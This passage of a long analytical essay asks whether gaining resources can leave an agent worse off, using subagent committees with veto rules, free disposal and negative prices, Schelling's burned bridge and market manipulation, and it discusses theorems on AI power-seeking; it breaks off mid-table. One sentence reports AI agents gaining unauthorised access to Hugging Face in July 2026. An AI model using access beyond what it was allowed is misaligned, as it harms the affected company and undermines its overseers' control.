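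The first and third premises follow from the four conditions. If disposal is free, and holding the resource has no side effects and requires no upkeep or attention, the default plan stays available with its old outcome. If the subagents can ignore bad options, they don't consent to plans that are worse for them. The second premise is an additional assumption about how the committee makes decisions, and no property of the resource can guarantee it.

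In one respect the result needs less than the set-inclusion proof, which required every old outcome to survive. Here only the outcome of the default plan has to survive. If the acquisition rules out a plan that the committee was never going to follow, nobody loses. (The default plan has to be what the committee really would have done, including any improvements it would have agreed on without the new resource.)

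The subagents don't need to share the same beliefs either. If outcomes are uncertain, each can calculate expected utility from its own probabilities and veto any plan it rates below the default. Differing beliefs are more of a problem for contracts between subagents. Wentworth and Lorell note that the contract they describe might not appeal to every subagent if the subagents expect different offers.

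A subagent with no grounds to object may still threaten to. For example, a flatmate who gains nothing from a new sofa might refuse to allow it until somebody else does the washing-up. The veto rule leaves out such threats, because it blocks a change only when it would make somebody worse off.

### Three subagents and two sites

Suppose a committee has three subagents. The archivist cares only about how many old texts are in its archive, the conservationist only about how much wetland stays undisturbed, and the mathematician only about how many theorems the committee proves. Under the default plan each has a utility of 10, which we can write as (10, 10, 10), in the same order.

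Somebody offers the committee a new site with servers. Running the servers would add 4 to the archivist's utility and 6 to the mathematician's. The site is far from the wetland, so it adds 0 to the conservationist's. The new utilities are (14, 10, 16). Nobody loses, so the acquisition passes.

Now suppose the offer is for a different site, where the servers need cooling water from the wetland. This site makes only one new plan possible, worth (18, 4, 16). The committee could still leave the servers off and carry on as before, so its feasible set has grown. But if it chooses the plan with the highest total, it will switch the servers on, because 38 is more than 30.

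The conservationist can foresee this, so it has good reason to veto the site. The default plan would still be available, but the others could abandon it without asking. If they needed the conservationist's consent to abandon the plan, it could let the committee have the site and veto the use of the cooling water later. Similarly, a mother might not mind her son owning a motorbike if he could never start it without her permission, but otherwise she may not want him to have one.

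### How three decision rules treat one loser

The three rules give different verdicts on the wetland site:

| Plan | Utilities | Sum | Product | Veto rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default plan | (10, 10, 10) | 30 | 1,000 | already in place |
| Servers away from the wetland | (14, 10, 16) | 40 | 2,240 | passes |
| Servers cooled from the wetland | (18, 4, 16) | 38 | 1,152 | fails |

Under a weighted sum, large enough gains for the others can outweigh any loss. The conservationist loses 6 from the wetland plan, while the other two gain a total of 14. To block the plan, the conservationist would need more than 14/6, or about 2.3, times the weight of each of the others. Even then, a plan with large enough gains for the archivist and the mathematician would pass. With equal weights, the committee would accept (18, 0, 16), which leaves the conservationist with nothing.

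Geometric rationality, a set of ideas about decision-making developed by the researcher Scott Garrabrant, uses products of utilities, which depend on proportional changes. The wetland plan multiplies the archivist's utility by 1.8, the conservationist's by 0.4 and the mathematician's by 1.6. This multiplies the product by 1.152, so the plan counts as an improvement. It would stop being one if the conservationist's utility fell below about 3.5. The product rule therefore allows a subagent to lose quite a lot, but no gain to the others could make up for a fall to zero.

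The post *unpacking geometric rationality* points out another difference. A product can favour a lottery over any single plan, but a sum never does. In this example, the product is highest if the committee adopts the wetland plan with about 63 percent probability and otherwise keeps the default. The expected utilities are then roughly (15.1, 6.2, 13.8), with a product of about 1,289. The conservationist loses less than it would under the wetland plan, but would still veto the lottery.

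Like the post, these products measure each subagent's utility from zero, as if it would have nothing without an agreement. But here each subagent can fall back on the default plan, which is worth 10 to it. Nash bargaining, the standard product rule in economics, measures gains from the fallback and excludes any option that leaves any subagent below it. With the default plan as the fallback, it rejects the wetland plan, as the veto rule does. Much of the disagreement between products and vetoes is therefore about what each subagent is entitled to if there is no deal.

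The veto rule also avoids comparing one subagent's utility with another's. Suppose we triple all the conservationist's numbers, which doesn't change its preferences. The wetland plan's utilities now sum to 46 and the default plan's to 50, so a committee that adds up utilities reverses its decision. The product and veto rules give the same results as before. But a drawback of the veto rule is that it would block (1000, 9.9, 1000) to spare the conservationist a loss of 0.1.

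### Why average-case results don't give unanimity

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, the paper whose 2021 version contains the counting theorem described earlier, define power as an average over goals. They start with a reward function, which assigns a number to every state of the environment. For each reward function, they take the best that an agent could do from its present state, leaving out the reward for that state because the agent is already in it. They then average over randomly drawn reward functions and rescale the answer:

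POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the current state, R(s) is its reward, V* is the highest total reward the agent can get from that state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight later rewards get.

Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent in a dead end gets the dead end's reward, which is 1/2 on average. An agent that can settle in either of two rooms picks the one with the higher reward and gets 2/3 on average. The two rooms therefore offer more POWER than the dead end.

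This does not help an agent that gets a reward of 1 in the dead end and 0 everywhere else. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that if we knew the agent had that goal, the dead end would have the most POWER. Similarly, in the three-subagent committee, the wetland plan raises average utility from 10 to about 12.7 but lowers the conservationist's utility by 6.

Average utility can rise even when most subagents end up worse off. If an acquisition raised the archivist's utility by 9 and lowered that of the other two by 1 each, the average would rise by more than 2, although two of the three would veto it. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions. They explain that POWER depends on the mean across goals, while what is best for most goals is more like a median.

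The theorems about "most" goals amount to a vote among all the rearranged versions of a reward function. Under the theorems' conditions, the state or action with more options wins or ties.

Thorstad gives an example of an agent that would vote the other way because it values being shut down at 3, the best states in a room on the left at 2, and the best states in a room on the right at 1. Other arrangements of the same numbers favour one of the rooms, but a subagent with the original numbers would veto a plan that prevented shutdown. No subagent on the committee has the rearranged goals, so they don't affect the vote.

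Sometimes there isn't even a majority. Tarsney has an example that we can put in terms of raffle prizes. One choice leads to a raffle with a 1/2 chance of a bicycle, a 1/3 chance of a guitar and a 1/6 chance of a tent. The other choice lets the agent pick between two raffles:

| | Bicycle | Guitar | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raffle A | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Raffle B | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Raffle A is a copy of the single raffle with the bicycle and the guitar swapped, and raffle B is an extra option. By the looser measure of power, which ignores what the outcomes are, the choice between A and B gives strictly more power than the single raffle. But everyone who prefers the bicycle to the guitar does better with the single raffle, and those who prefer the guitar do better with the choice of two. Agents with random goals split evenly between the two, and a committee with one subagent of each kind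 could not agree on which to take.

In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) extended these results to a wide range of decision procedures. He showed that as the power at stake grows, a greater proportion of an agent's possible settings lead it to seek power. A high proportion may be enough to worry about in a single agent, but under a veto rule, even one committee member that doesn't seek power can block the acquisition.

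### Does the failure of one condition break agreement?

Subagents can still agree unanimously to an acquisition when one of the four conditions behind the unanimity result fails. They are no longer guaranteed to lose nothing from the acquisition, but a subagent has grounds for a veto only if it would lose more than it gains.

The site away from the wetland adds 4, 0 and 6 for the three subagents. If the committee has to pay a guard for as long as it owns the site, and this leaves each subagent worse off by 1, the net changes are 3, −1 and 5, so the conservationist vetoes the site. The conservationist loses no more from paying the guard than the others do, but it had no gain to offset the loss. If the servers could also track water levels in the wetland, and this were worth 2 to the conservationist, the net changes would be 3, 1 and 5, and the site would pass even with the guard.

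Agreement is therefore easiest to lose when a subagent gains nothing, and this can happen in a committee even with a resource that would help each member alone. In the raffle that illustrated Tarsney's interiority relation, extra money helped a single ticket holder by letting them shift some probability to their favourite prize. Suppose instead that three subagents share the ticket, and one wants only the bicycle, another only the guitar and the third only the tent. Any shift towards one prize takes probability from another, so at least one subagent vetoes it.

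The three subagents would still accept the money if they had to give up nothing for it, and would then leave it unused. But they would all refuse it if keeping it slightly reduced each one's chance of getting the prize it wants.

The risk of a veto also grows with the number of subagents, as in the earlier example of a committee of ten. If there are 20 subagents, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of a net loss from some acquisition, the chance that nobody loses is about 36 percent. For the committee to approve 95 percent of the time, each subagent's chance of a loss would have to be about 1 in 390.

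The 5 percent is an invented figure, and independence is a strong assumption. If all 20 subagents' losses always coincided, the acquisition would pass 95 percent of the time and be rejected unanimously the other 5 percent. If instead there were a 3 percent chance of something that harms all of them, such as a rival's response, and the rest of each subagent's 5 percent risk were independent, the acquisition would pass about 64 percent of the time.

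Correlation can also make agreement less likely. If each of the 20 subagents had a 5 percent chance of losing and no two ever lost together, those chances would add up to 100 percent, so one subagent would always lose. This could nearly happen if the committee has a single site and each way of using it makes a different subagent worse off.

The number of subagents therefore matters less than how different their interests are. Twenty archivists who want the same texts gain or lose together, so in practice they hold only one veto. The group's decisions might change if a conservationist joined, but not if another such archivist did.

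## Resources that cannot be discarded freely

When a subagent vetoes an acquisition, it is often because the committee couldn't get rid of the resource afterwards. Economists have studied this problem closely because a standard assumption in their theory of markets rules it out.

### What economists assume

Gérard Debreu's *Theory of Value* (1959) is a classic statement of general equilibrium theory, which asks whether a single set of prices can balance supply and demand in every market at once. In this theory, a list of numbers describes what a firm does, with outputs as positive numbers and inputs as negative ones. Free disposal means that if a list is possible, so is any smaller one. If Y is the set of lists that are possible for the firm:

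if y ∈ Y and z ≤ y, then z ∈ Y

A smaller list has less output or uses more inputs. For example, a bakery that can make 50 loaves from a sack of flour can also make 40, because it can throw ten away.

Free disposal seems harmless for loaves, but *Existence of Equilibria in Large Competitive Markets with Bads* (Anderson, Duanmu and colleagues, 2025) shows that it has an unrealistic implication for a power station. In the example, burning one unit of coal produces one unit of electricity and one of carbon dioxide. Listing carbon dioxide, coal and electricity in that order, with inputs negative, we can write this as (1, −1, 1). The list (0, −1, 1) is smaller, so free disposal implies that the station could burn the same coal for the same electricity and produce no carbon dioxide. In reality the gas still goes into the atmosphere, and the assumption only leaves it uncounted.

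Economists had a technical reason for assuming free disposal, which *The Role of the Assumptions for the Existence of a General Equilibrium* (Ahumada, 2024) explains for newcomers to the theory. The assumption guarantees that no equilibrium price is negative, since nobody will pay to have something taken away if they can throw it away for nothing. The usual proof that an equilibrium exists relies on a fixed-point theorem, which works only if the set of possible price lists is closed, bounded and convex. Only relative prices matter, so economists scale each list until it adds up to 1. Prices of 2 and 6, for example, become 0.25 and 0.75. If no price is negative, the scaled lists form such a set. With negative prices, the scaling itself can fail, because prices of 1 and −1 add up to 0 however they are scaled.

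Anderson and colleagues prove that one firm with free disposal is enough to rule out negative equilibrium prices. If the price of a bag of rubbish were −£5, whoever took a bag would also receive £5. A firm that could make rubbish vanish at no cost would earn £5 on every bag it took. Its profit would have no upper limit, so −£5 can't be an equilibrium price.

According to *Free Disposal* (Bergstrom, 2018), an entry in a dictionary of economics, a single consumer can also keep a good such as rubbish from having a negative price in a competitive equilibrium, provided that the consumer finds the good at least harmless and still wants more of something else. A committee with a veto rule works differently, because any subagent that minds the rubbish can keep it out.

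### Doing without the assumption

*A Proof of the Existence of Equilibrium without the Free Disposal Assumption* (Hart and Kuhn, 1975) and *How to Discard Free Disposability* (Bergstrom, 1976) showed that the theory does not require free disposal. Bergstrom also dropped the assumption that preferences are monotone, and replaced neither assumption with a new one. Ahumada notes that Debreu had already proved a theorem in 1956 that allowed some negative prices.

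When people can't discard a surplus, its price has to be able to fall below zero, until somebody is paid enough to take it. With free disposal, the price would stop at zero and people would throw away whatever was left over. The fixed-point theorem can still apply, because the set of all price vectors up to a certain length, with positive or negative entries, is also closed, bounded and convex. Repullo's *The Existence of Equilibrium without Free Disposal* (1987) later used Bergstrom's procedure for economies where trading itself is costly.

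Negative prices divide a burden among people but don't remove it. Anderson and colleagues discuss an example by the economist Chiaki Hara, which we can put in terms of rubbish. Two neighbours each have £2 and one bag of rubbish. The first neighbour's utility is their money minus half the square of the number of bags they end up with. The second minds rubbish more, so their utility is their money minus the whole square.

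| | First neighbour | Second neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Each keeps their own bag | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| They trade at −£1.33 a bag | 1.56 | 1.11 |
| Both discard their bags at no cost | 2.00 | 2.00 |

At the equilibrium price, the second neighbour pays the first neighbour 44p to take a third of a bag of rubbish. Both gain from the trade, but they would be much better off if they could discard the rubbish or had never had any.

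As the number of people grows, more of the garbage ends up with those who mind it least. In Hara's version with a thousand people and a bag each, the most tolerant person ends up with about 134 bags. With a continuum of people, a common assumption in models of large markets, no equilibrium exists. Anderson and colleagues solve this by limiting how much each person can physically absorb. For example, someone with a field can accept garbage for money only until the field is full. Bergstrom needed no such assumption for a finite number of people.

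They also point out that free disposal is the right assumption when discarding a thing affects nobody else. If the neighbours could make their rubbish vanish, there would be no reason to make them trade it. Negative prices are useful when one person's disposal pollutes someone else's surroundings, because they reward people for dealing with the waste properly. The same problem arises in our three-subagent committee. If the archivist empties a tank of chemicals into the wetland, the archivist loses nothing, but the conservationist does. So disposal has to be free by every subagent's own goal, not just by the goal of the one that does it.

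### Throwing away utility

Cooperative game theory, which studies how groups divide the gains from working together, has its own assumption of free disposal. Salamanca Lugo's *A Note on the Free Disposal Assumption and the Egalitarian Solutions* distinguishes between discarding goods and discarding utility. People can discard utility if, whenever a group can reach some set of utilities, it can also reach any set in which nobody has more and some have less. People who can throw away goods can lower their utility in this way when preferences are monotone, and they could also do it by burning money.

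Assuming that people can harm themselves is useful, though it seems odd. Suppose two players get nothing unless they cooperate, in which case the first gets 1/3 and the second gets 2/3. They can also toss a coin, weighted however they like, to decide whether to cooperate. An egalitarian solution must give them equal gains without leaving an outcome that both would prefer. Their gains are equal here only if both get nothing, and both would prefer to cooperate. But if the second player can discard 1/3, each can get 1/3, and no other available outcome would make both better off. Salamanca Lugo adds that destroying some of the proceeds can serve as a threat.

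Disposing of resources is easy to confuse with disposing of utility, but only the first helps with unwanted resources. The man with five apples could raise his score from 2 to 7 by throwing away two apples, but throwing away utility could only have lowered it. A subagent stuck with a harmful resource likewise gains nothing from being able to make itself worse off.

### Negative prices in practice

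On 20 April 2020, the US benchmark contract for crude oil to be delivered in May settled at −$37.63 a barrel, down from $18.27 on the previous trading day. The pandemic had cut demand for fuel, and the contract was due to expire the next day. Anyone who still held it then would have to collect the oil at Cushing, Oklahoma, where most of the storage was full or already booked. A contract covers 1,000 barrels, so a holder who sold at the settlement price paid $37,630 to get rid of each one.

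On the same day, the contract for June delivery settled at $20.43, so oil itself was still valuable. What had no value was the obligation to collect it from one particular town in May. Neither of Bergstrom's conditions for a non-negative price held there, because nobody could pour away large amounts of oil without harm and few people had anywhere to put it.

Negative prices are much more common for electricity. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, the wholesale price for the following day was below zero for 301 hours in 2023 and 457 hours in 2024, about 5 percent of that year. It fell to −€500 per megawatt-hour, the lowest price the exchange allowed, for one hour on 2 July 2023. Supply and demand on a grid must match at every moment, and stopping and restarting a large power station is expensive, so its operator may prefer to pay customers to use the electricity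 for a few hours.

These figures probably overstate how hard it is to discard electricity. Some owners of wind and solar plants receive a subsidy for every unit they generate, so they may keep generating at a slightly negative price even if they could switch off at almost no cost. The oil price is clearer evidence, since it shows what people would pay to avoid taking physical delivery.

### Why things are hard to get rid of

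Removal often costs money. An old car needs a tow truck, and a roof containing asbestos needs a specialist. Suppose a plot of land would be worth £50,000 empty, but it has a derelict factory on it that would cost £80,000 to demolish. An owner who has to demolish the factory should pay up to £30,000 for somebody else to take the plot.

The law may also forbid owners to abandon their property. American law generally lets owners abandon movable things but not land, as Lior Strahilevitz describes in *The Right to Abandon* (2010). In a 1995 Pennsylvania case, *Pocono Springs Civic Association v. MacKenzie*, a couple owned a vacant lot that they couldn't build on because the ground was unsuitable for a sewage system. They tried to sell the lot, offered it to the homeowners' association for nothing, stopped paying the property tax and signed a statement that they had abandoned it. The court held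 that they still owned the lot and owed the association its fees.

A rule like this protects other people. If the owners of polluted land could abandon it whenever they liked, their neighbours or taxpayers would have to deal with the pollution.

Some resources come with liabilities. Under US law, somebody who buys contaminated land can become responsible for cleaning up pollution that an earlier owner caused. A partner in an ordinary partnership may have to pay the partnership's debts out of their own savings. Limited liability gives a company's shareholders something close to free disposal, because they can lose only what they put in. The company's creditors bear any further losses.

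Disposal can also take time. A tenant who must give twelve months' notice still owes a year's rent after deciding to leave. Selling a house may take just as long, and the owner bears any fall in its price until it sells.

Information is a special case, because people can't choose to unlearn it. The woman with the umbrella could simply act as if she had never heard the forecast, but a reader who has just learned how a detective novel ends can't get the surprise back by pretending not to know. If one subagent is curious about the ending and another wants to be surprised, the second has a good reason to veto looking at the last page.

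Knowledge can also create duties. In many places, a homeowner who learns of a serious defect from a surveyor's report has to tell prospective buyers about it. Tearing up the report doesn't put the owner back in the position of someone who never ordered it.

### Disposal as an option to leave

Bergstrom opens his dictionary entry with a scene from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*. Alice wants to buy an egg from a Sheep, who charges fivepence farthing for one egg and twopence for two, but anyone who buys two must eat both. Alice buys one, because she thinks they "mightn't be at all nice".

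She is paying threepence farthing to avoid having to eat a second egg. If she could throw it away, buying two would be better however the eggs tasted, because she would save the money and could still eat as few as she liked.

Free disposal therefore works like an option to leave. Let V be what a resource turns out to be worth to an agent, compared with not having it. An agent that has to keep the resource gets V. An agent that can discard it at no cost after learning V gets V or 0, whichever is higher. The value of being able to leave is the average difference between the two:

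value of leaving = average of max(V, 0) − average of V = average of max(−V, 0)

The option to discard a resource is worth the average loss it lets the agent avoid, counting outcomes without a loss as zero. If the resource can't turn out badly, the option is worthless. For example, a right to return a gift adds nothing if the gift is certainly worth 2. But if the gift is equally likely to be worth 12 or −8, its average value is still 2, and a right to return it after learning its value raises the average to 6.

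We can apply this to the site away from the wetland, which offered the committee's three subagents gains of 4, 0 and 6. Suppose the site now has a 0.2 probability of being contaminated, and the committee can find out only after acquiring it. A contaminated site is useless. Each subagent would lose 5 if the committee cleared the site and got rid of it, and 10 if the committee kept it.

Since 5 is less than 10, the committee would clear the site. The archivist's expected change is then 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 2.2. The other figures follow in the same way:

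| Expected change in utility | Archivist | Conservationist | Mathematician |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contaminated site has to be kept, at a cost of 10 | 1.2 | −2 | 2.8 |
| The committee can clear it, at a cost of 5 | 2.2 | −1 | 3.8 |
| The committee can discard it at no cost | 3.2 | 0 | 4.8 |

The conservationist vetoes the site unless disposal is free. Being able to discard the site for free, instead of paying to clear it, is worth 1 to every subagent, but it changes only the conservationist's decision, because the others would accept the site anyway.

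To accept a site that costs 5 to clear, a subagent needs a large enough gain when the site is clean. If g is this gain, the subagent breaks even when

0.8 × g = 0.2 × 5, so g = 1.25

The conservationist gains 0, which is not enough. In an earlier example, tracking water levels in the wetland was worth 2 to the conservationist. If the servers also did this, its expected change would be 0.8 × 2 − 1 = 0.6 and the site would pass.

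The conservationist would refuse the site at any probability of contamination above zero. The archivist would accept it up to a probability of 4/9, or about 44 percent, and the mathematician up to about 55 percent.

Reliable information can substitute for free disposal. If the committee could test the soil for free before deciding, it would decline a contaminated site, and the expected changes would again be 3.2, 0 and 4.8. But if each subagent had to bear part of the test's cost, the conservationist would veto the test as well.

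Contamination has hurt every subagent so far, so they have agreed about when to leave. Suppose instead that the servers still work on a contaminated site, but the pollution seeps into the wetland and leaves the conservationist 10 worse off. The changes are (4, −10, 6) if the site is contaminated and (4, 0, 6) if it isn't. Even if the committee can discard the site freely, the archivist and the mathematician won't want to.

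If disposal needed everyone's consent, the other subagents would veto it. The conservationist would then face an expected loss of 2, so it would block the acquisition. If any subagent could insist on returning to the default plan, the expected changes would be 3.2, 0 and 4.8, and no subagent would object to the acquisition. Free disposal protects a subagent only if that subagent can make the committee dispose of the resource, whereas a single agent can decide to do so itself.

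### Why not just keep it?

An agent doesn't need to discard a resource if it can keep it unused without harm, as with a book on a shelf or an aunt's money in a drawer. But keeping the contaminated site unused leaves each subagent 10 worse off, twice the loss from clearing it.

An agent with an unwanted resource can use it, leave it idle or get rid of it, and will choose whichever is least bad. The resource is harmless only if at least one of these options leaves the agent no worse off than if it had never acquired the resource. This must hold however the resource turns out, or the gains in the good cases must make up for the losses in the bad ones.

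Standard economic theory contains a version of the same reply. Anderson and colleagues note that the theory tacitly lets buyers leave their purchases unconsumed, like old food in the fridge. If garbage has a negative price, this leads to the absurd result that people could collect payment for accepting endless amounts of it and then leave it lying around. The model therefore requires anyone who is paid to take a harmful good to absorb or eliminate it.

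An agent could also refuse any resource that it can neither discard nor safely leave idle. This is often sensible, but it means admitting that some resources do hurt. Many traders who held oil contracts in April 2020 had never intended to use any oil. They had planned to sell before the delivery date, and some had to pay others to take the contracts.

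## Effects of holding resources on other agents and on the surroundings

Leaving a resource unused avoids the trouble of disposing of it, but this is safe only if the resource's presence changes nothing else. A woman who walks home wearing a gold watch can take the same streets as she would without it, but the watch may attract thieves.

### How the proof fails

The set-inclusion proof assumes that every old outcome stays available. An agent that gains a resource can usually still take all its old actions, but those actions may have different results if outcomes depend on what the agent holds as well as on what it does.

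Let S be the agent's short menu, without the resource, and L its longer menu, with it. Everything in S is also in L. Let r₀ stand for the circumstances if the agent doesn't have the resource, and r₁ for the circumstances if it does. These include the state of the surroundings and whatever other people have done before the agent chooses. Finally, let V(L, r₁) be the highest score that the agent can get from menu L in circumstances r₁, and so on. The total change from acquiring the resource, V(L, r₁) − V(S, r₀), is the sum of two parts:

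gain from options = V(L, r₁) − V(S, r₁)

effect of circumstances = V(S, r₁) − V(S, r₀)

The gain from options compares two menus in the same circumstances. The set-inclusion proof applies to it, so it can't be negative. The effect of circumstances compares the same menu in different circumstances, and it can be positive, negative or zero. If holding the resources doesn't change the circumstances, r₀ and r₁ are the same and the original proof applies. Otherwise, the agent is worse off whenever its loss from the change in circumstances exceeds its gain from options.

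Holding a resource can change an agent's circumstances because other agents respond, as the thief does, or because the resource physically affects something the agent values. These cases need separate treatment, mainly because an agent can sometimes keep other agents from responding by keeping the resource secret.

### The defender's bridge

The economist Thomas Schelling made the best-known argument that options can hurt their owner. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he argued that somebody who burns the bridges behind them may gain an advantage over an opponent, because they can no longer give way.

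Suppose an army is deciding whether to attack a defender who has a river at her back. If there is a bridge, she can retreat over it. The scores are:

| | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker stays away | 0 | 5 |
| The attacker attacks and the defender fights | −2 | 1 |
| The attacker attacks and the defender retreats | 3 | 2 |

If the defender has a bridge, she will retreat when the army comes, because retreating gives her 2 and fighting gives her 1. The attacker can work this out, so he attacks and she gets 2. Without a bridge she would have to fight, which would leave the attacker with −2, so he stays away and she gets 5.

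Once the army has arrived, the bridge raises the defender's score from 1 to 2. But the bridge also brings the army, and an attack lowers the score of a defender who can only fight from 5 to 1. The gain from options is 1 and the effect of circumstances is −4, so the bridge leaves her 3 worse off.

She doesn't make a mistake. She would like to promise never to use the bridge, but the attacker has no reason to believe her, since breaking the promise would be her best choice after an attack. Ignoring the bridge would help only if he could be sure in advance that she would.

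Burning the bridge helps her only if the attacker finds out. Suppose she burns it at night, and he notices with probability q. If he doesn't notice, he attacks, and she has to fight. Her expected score is 5q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 4q, which is higher than the 2 she would get by keeping the bridge only if q is more than 1/4.

The heir had to get rid of the horse without being seen, but the defender has to let the attacker see that the bridge is gone, because the attacker already knows about the bridge.

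Her best option is to keep the bridge and convince the attacker that she has burned it. If he assigns probability p to the bridge being gone, he expects −2p + 3(1 − p) from attacking, so he stays away if p is more than 3/5. She then gets 5 and still has a way out if he attacks by mistake.

A bargainer can sometimes do better by making some of his own options worse. Schelling gives the example of a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to convince the seller that he won't go above $16,000. The buyer could make an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and forfeit $5,000 if he does. Paying $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. If the seller knows about the bet and would rather have $16,000 than no sale, the buyer gets the house for $16,000.

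Giving up options doesn't always help. If the seller has already made a similar bet never to accept less than $17,000, there may be no sale. Burning a bridge is foolish if the army is coming anyway. The example refutes the claim that more options never hurt, but it doesn't show that they usually hurt.

### Physical effects

Suppose a town fills a reservoir in case of drought, flooding a meadow. Even if the town never uses the water, residents can still do everything they did before except visit the meadow. Whether that is a loss depends on the person. For a resident who never went there, the effect of circumstances is zero, so the reservoir can only help. A botanist who studied the meadow's orchids may lose far more than the water is worth to her.

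The reservoir drowns the orchids whether or not anybody knows about it, but strategic responses depend on what other people believe. Burglars may break into a house rumoured to have gold under the floor even if there is none, and they may pass by a house with real gold that nobody has heard about.

Some cases fall between effects on other agents and effects on the surroundings. A full grain store attracts rats, which respond to the smell but have no beliefs about the farmer's plans. A sealed bin keeps them away by containing the smell, much as secrecy keeps burglars away.

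A strategic response can also have physical effects. If a neighbour sees the town's reservoir and builds one of its own upstream, the new reservoir floods a second meadow. The town could have prevented this by hiding its reservoir, if that were possible, but the first meadow would still have been flooded. Similarly, an agent so powerful that nobody can hurt it might not worry about how others respond, but it could still flood something it values.

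### Theft, taxes and arms races

Theft counts against the claim that more resources never hurt only if the thief does further damage, such as breaking the owner's wrist. A woman who loses only her gold watch is left with what she would have had if she had never owned one.

A tax works in the same way. The owner still gains from a new resource if the tax takes only part of its value, but some taxes exceed that value. From 1747, an English house with fewer than ten windows was exempt from the window tax, while a house with ten to fourteen paid sixpence a year for each of them. Adding a tenth window therefore made the other nine taxable and cost the household five shillings a year, even if nobody used the new window.

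In *The Window Tax*, Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab (2015) studied local tax records from the following decade and found unusually many houses with nine, fourteen or nineteen windows, just below the points where the rate went up. Many owners bricked up windows. Windows were hard to hide, since assessors could count them from the street.

In an arms race, the harm comes from a rival acquiring the same resource. Suppose two states each have a score of 10, and a missile adds 3 to its owner's score and takes 4 from the other state's. The first state to buy a missile raises its score to 13, but once the other state buys one too, both have 9. Neither state can do better by scrapping its missile alone, because its score would drop to 6. Leaving the missile in its silo doesn't help either, since the rival is responding to its existence.

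OpenAI paused some training after its agents gained unauthorised access to the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. This is an example of a response to agents acquiring resources, but it does not test the theorem.

### A trader who gains by throwing goods away

Resources can also hurt their owner by changing prices, even if nobody wants to harm the owner. *A note on Gale's example* (Aumann and Peleg, 1974) describes a trader who gains by discarding half of what she owns. We can call her Alice and let the goods be bread and cheese.

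Alice has 20 loaves and Bob has 10 cheeses. They have the same tastes, and they trade at the price that balances supply and demand. Alice ends up with 4 loaves and 2 cheeses. If she throws away 10 loaves before the market opens, she ends up with 5 loaves and 5 cheeses, which is more of both.

Alice gains by destroying half her bread because this lowers the price of cheese. With 20 loaves and 10 cheeses in the economy, cheese is scarce and costs 8 loaves, so she trades 16 loaves for 2 cheeses. With 10 of each, a loaf buys eight times as much cheese, and she trades 5 loaves for 5 cheeses.

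Lahiri (2008), in *Manipulation of market equilibrium via endowments*, gives a scoring rule that produces these numbers at one-tenth of the size. Somebody with fewer than two cheeses for every three loaves scores 1 for each loaf and 8 for each cheese. Anybody with relatively more cheese scores 3.8 for each item of either kind. At the original size, the results are:

| | Alice's score | Bob's score |
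|---|---|---|
| Alice takes all 20 loaves to market | 20 | 80 |
| Alice destroys 10 loaves first | 38 | 38 |
| Alice hides 10 loaves and eats them afterwards | 55 | 38 |

Suppose Alice starts in the middle row, with 10 loaves, and somebody gives her 10 more. If all the loaves go to market, her score falls from 38 to 20. The gift is worth 10 to her at the new price, so the gain from options is 10. The change in price lowers the value of her original loaves from 38 to 10, so the effect of circumstances is −28.

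Alice does best in the last row, where she has the extra bread and nobody else knows. The gift makes her worse off only because the price reflects everything she owns, whether or not she would have chosen to sell it. In the standard model of a market, traders ignore how their own decisions affect prices. If Alice could see that selling less would raise the price of bread, she would keep the gift at home and would no longer be worse off for having it.

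Lahiri shows that the same thing can happen with simpler tastes than the unusual ones in this example. Suppose a baker has six cakes and one customer. The baker and the customer each value their first two cakes at £10 apiece and any others at £1. Only four of the six cakes are worth £10 to anybody, so the price is £1. If the baker sells three and eats three, she gets £3 in cash and £21 worth of cake, or £24 in total. If she destroys three, cakes become scarce and the price rises to £10. She can then sell two and eat one, for a total of £30. If she hides three instead, she can sell two at £10 and eat the other four, for a total of £42.

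These markets are tiny, and Lahiri acknowledges that the effect is very small in a competitive economy with many traders. A farmer who burns some of his wheat has less to sell at the same price. The examples matter more for an agent large enough to move prices, such as a state that owns much of the world's supply of a metal.

### Can better rules prevent this?

According to Lahiri, Andrew Postlewaite proved in 1979 that this problem extends well beyond markets. He showed that traders can manipulate a rule for exchanging goods by tampering with what they own, if the rule never leaves a trader worse off than not trading and never passes up a change that would benefit someone without harming anyone else. Markets meet both conditions, and so would most rules that anyone would want to replace them with.

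Lahiri adds an exception for destruction in economies where people value goods in money, as the baker does. In this case, one trader takes all the gains from exchange and pays everybody else exactly what their goods are worth to them. The others can't gain by destroying anything, because they would receive less.

This rule would give people no reason to destroy their property, but they may still gain by hiding it. Suppose a woman has two jars of honey, and values the first at £1 and the second at 50p. A buyer who values each jar at £2 takes both and pays her £1.50. If she hides one, he pays £1 for the jar he can see, and she keeps the other, which is now worth £1 to her because it is her only jar. She ends up with £2 in value instead of £1.50. Lahiri compares this to failing to declare taxable income, which is much more common than destroying savings.

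Agents can also have an incentive to inflate their holdings. Thomson (2024), in *On the manipulability of allocation rules through endowment augmentation*, studied traders who pretend to have more than they do, or who borrow goods from outsiders and return them after the exchange. He found that markets are vulnerable to this as well. Similarly, a landlord may prefer a tenant with large savings, even if the tenant never touches them. The effect of circumstances is positive in such cases, so a theory that considered only thieves and rivals would overstate the dangers of holding resources.

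### The transfer paradox

Alice could have refused the extra loaves or hidden them. The transfer paradox is harder to escape. In this paradox, one country gives wealth to another and, once prices have adjusted, the giver is richer and the recipient poorer. Kang and Rasmusen (2016), in *The Transfer Paradox*, trace the debate to 1929, when John Maynard Keynes and Bertil Ohlin argued about the effects of German reparations after the First World War. Wassily Leontief gave the first rigorous example in 1936.

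In one of Kang and Rasmusen's examples, three countries trade apples and butter. Each wants them in a fixed ratio, so its score is the amount of butter it can eat with the right number of apples.

| | Donor | Recipient | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns at the start | 100 apples | 100 butter | 100 apples |
| Apples wanted with each unit of butter | 1 | 2 | 4 |
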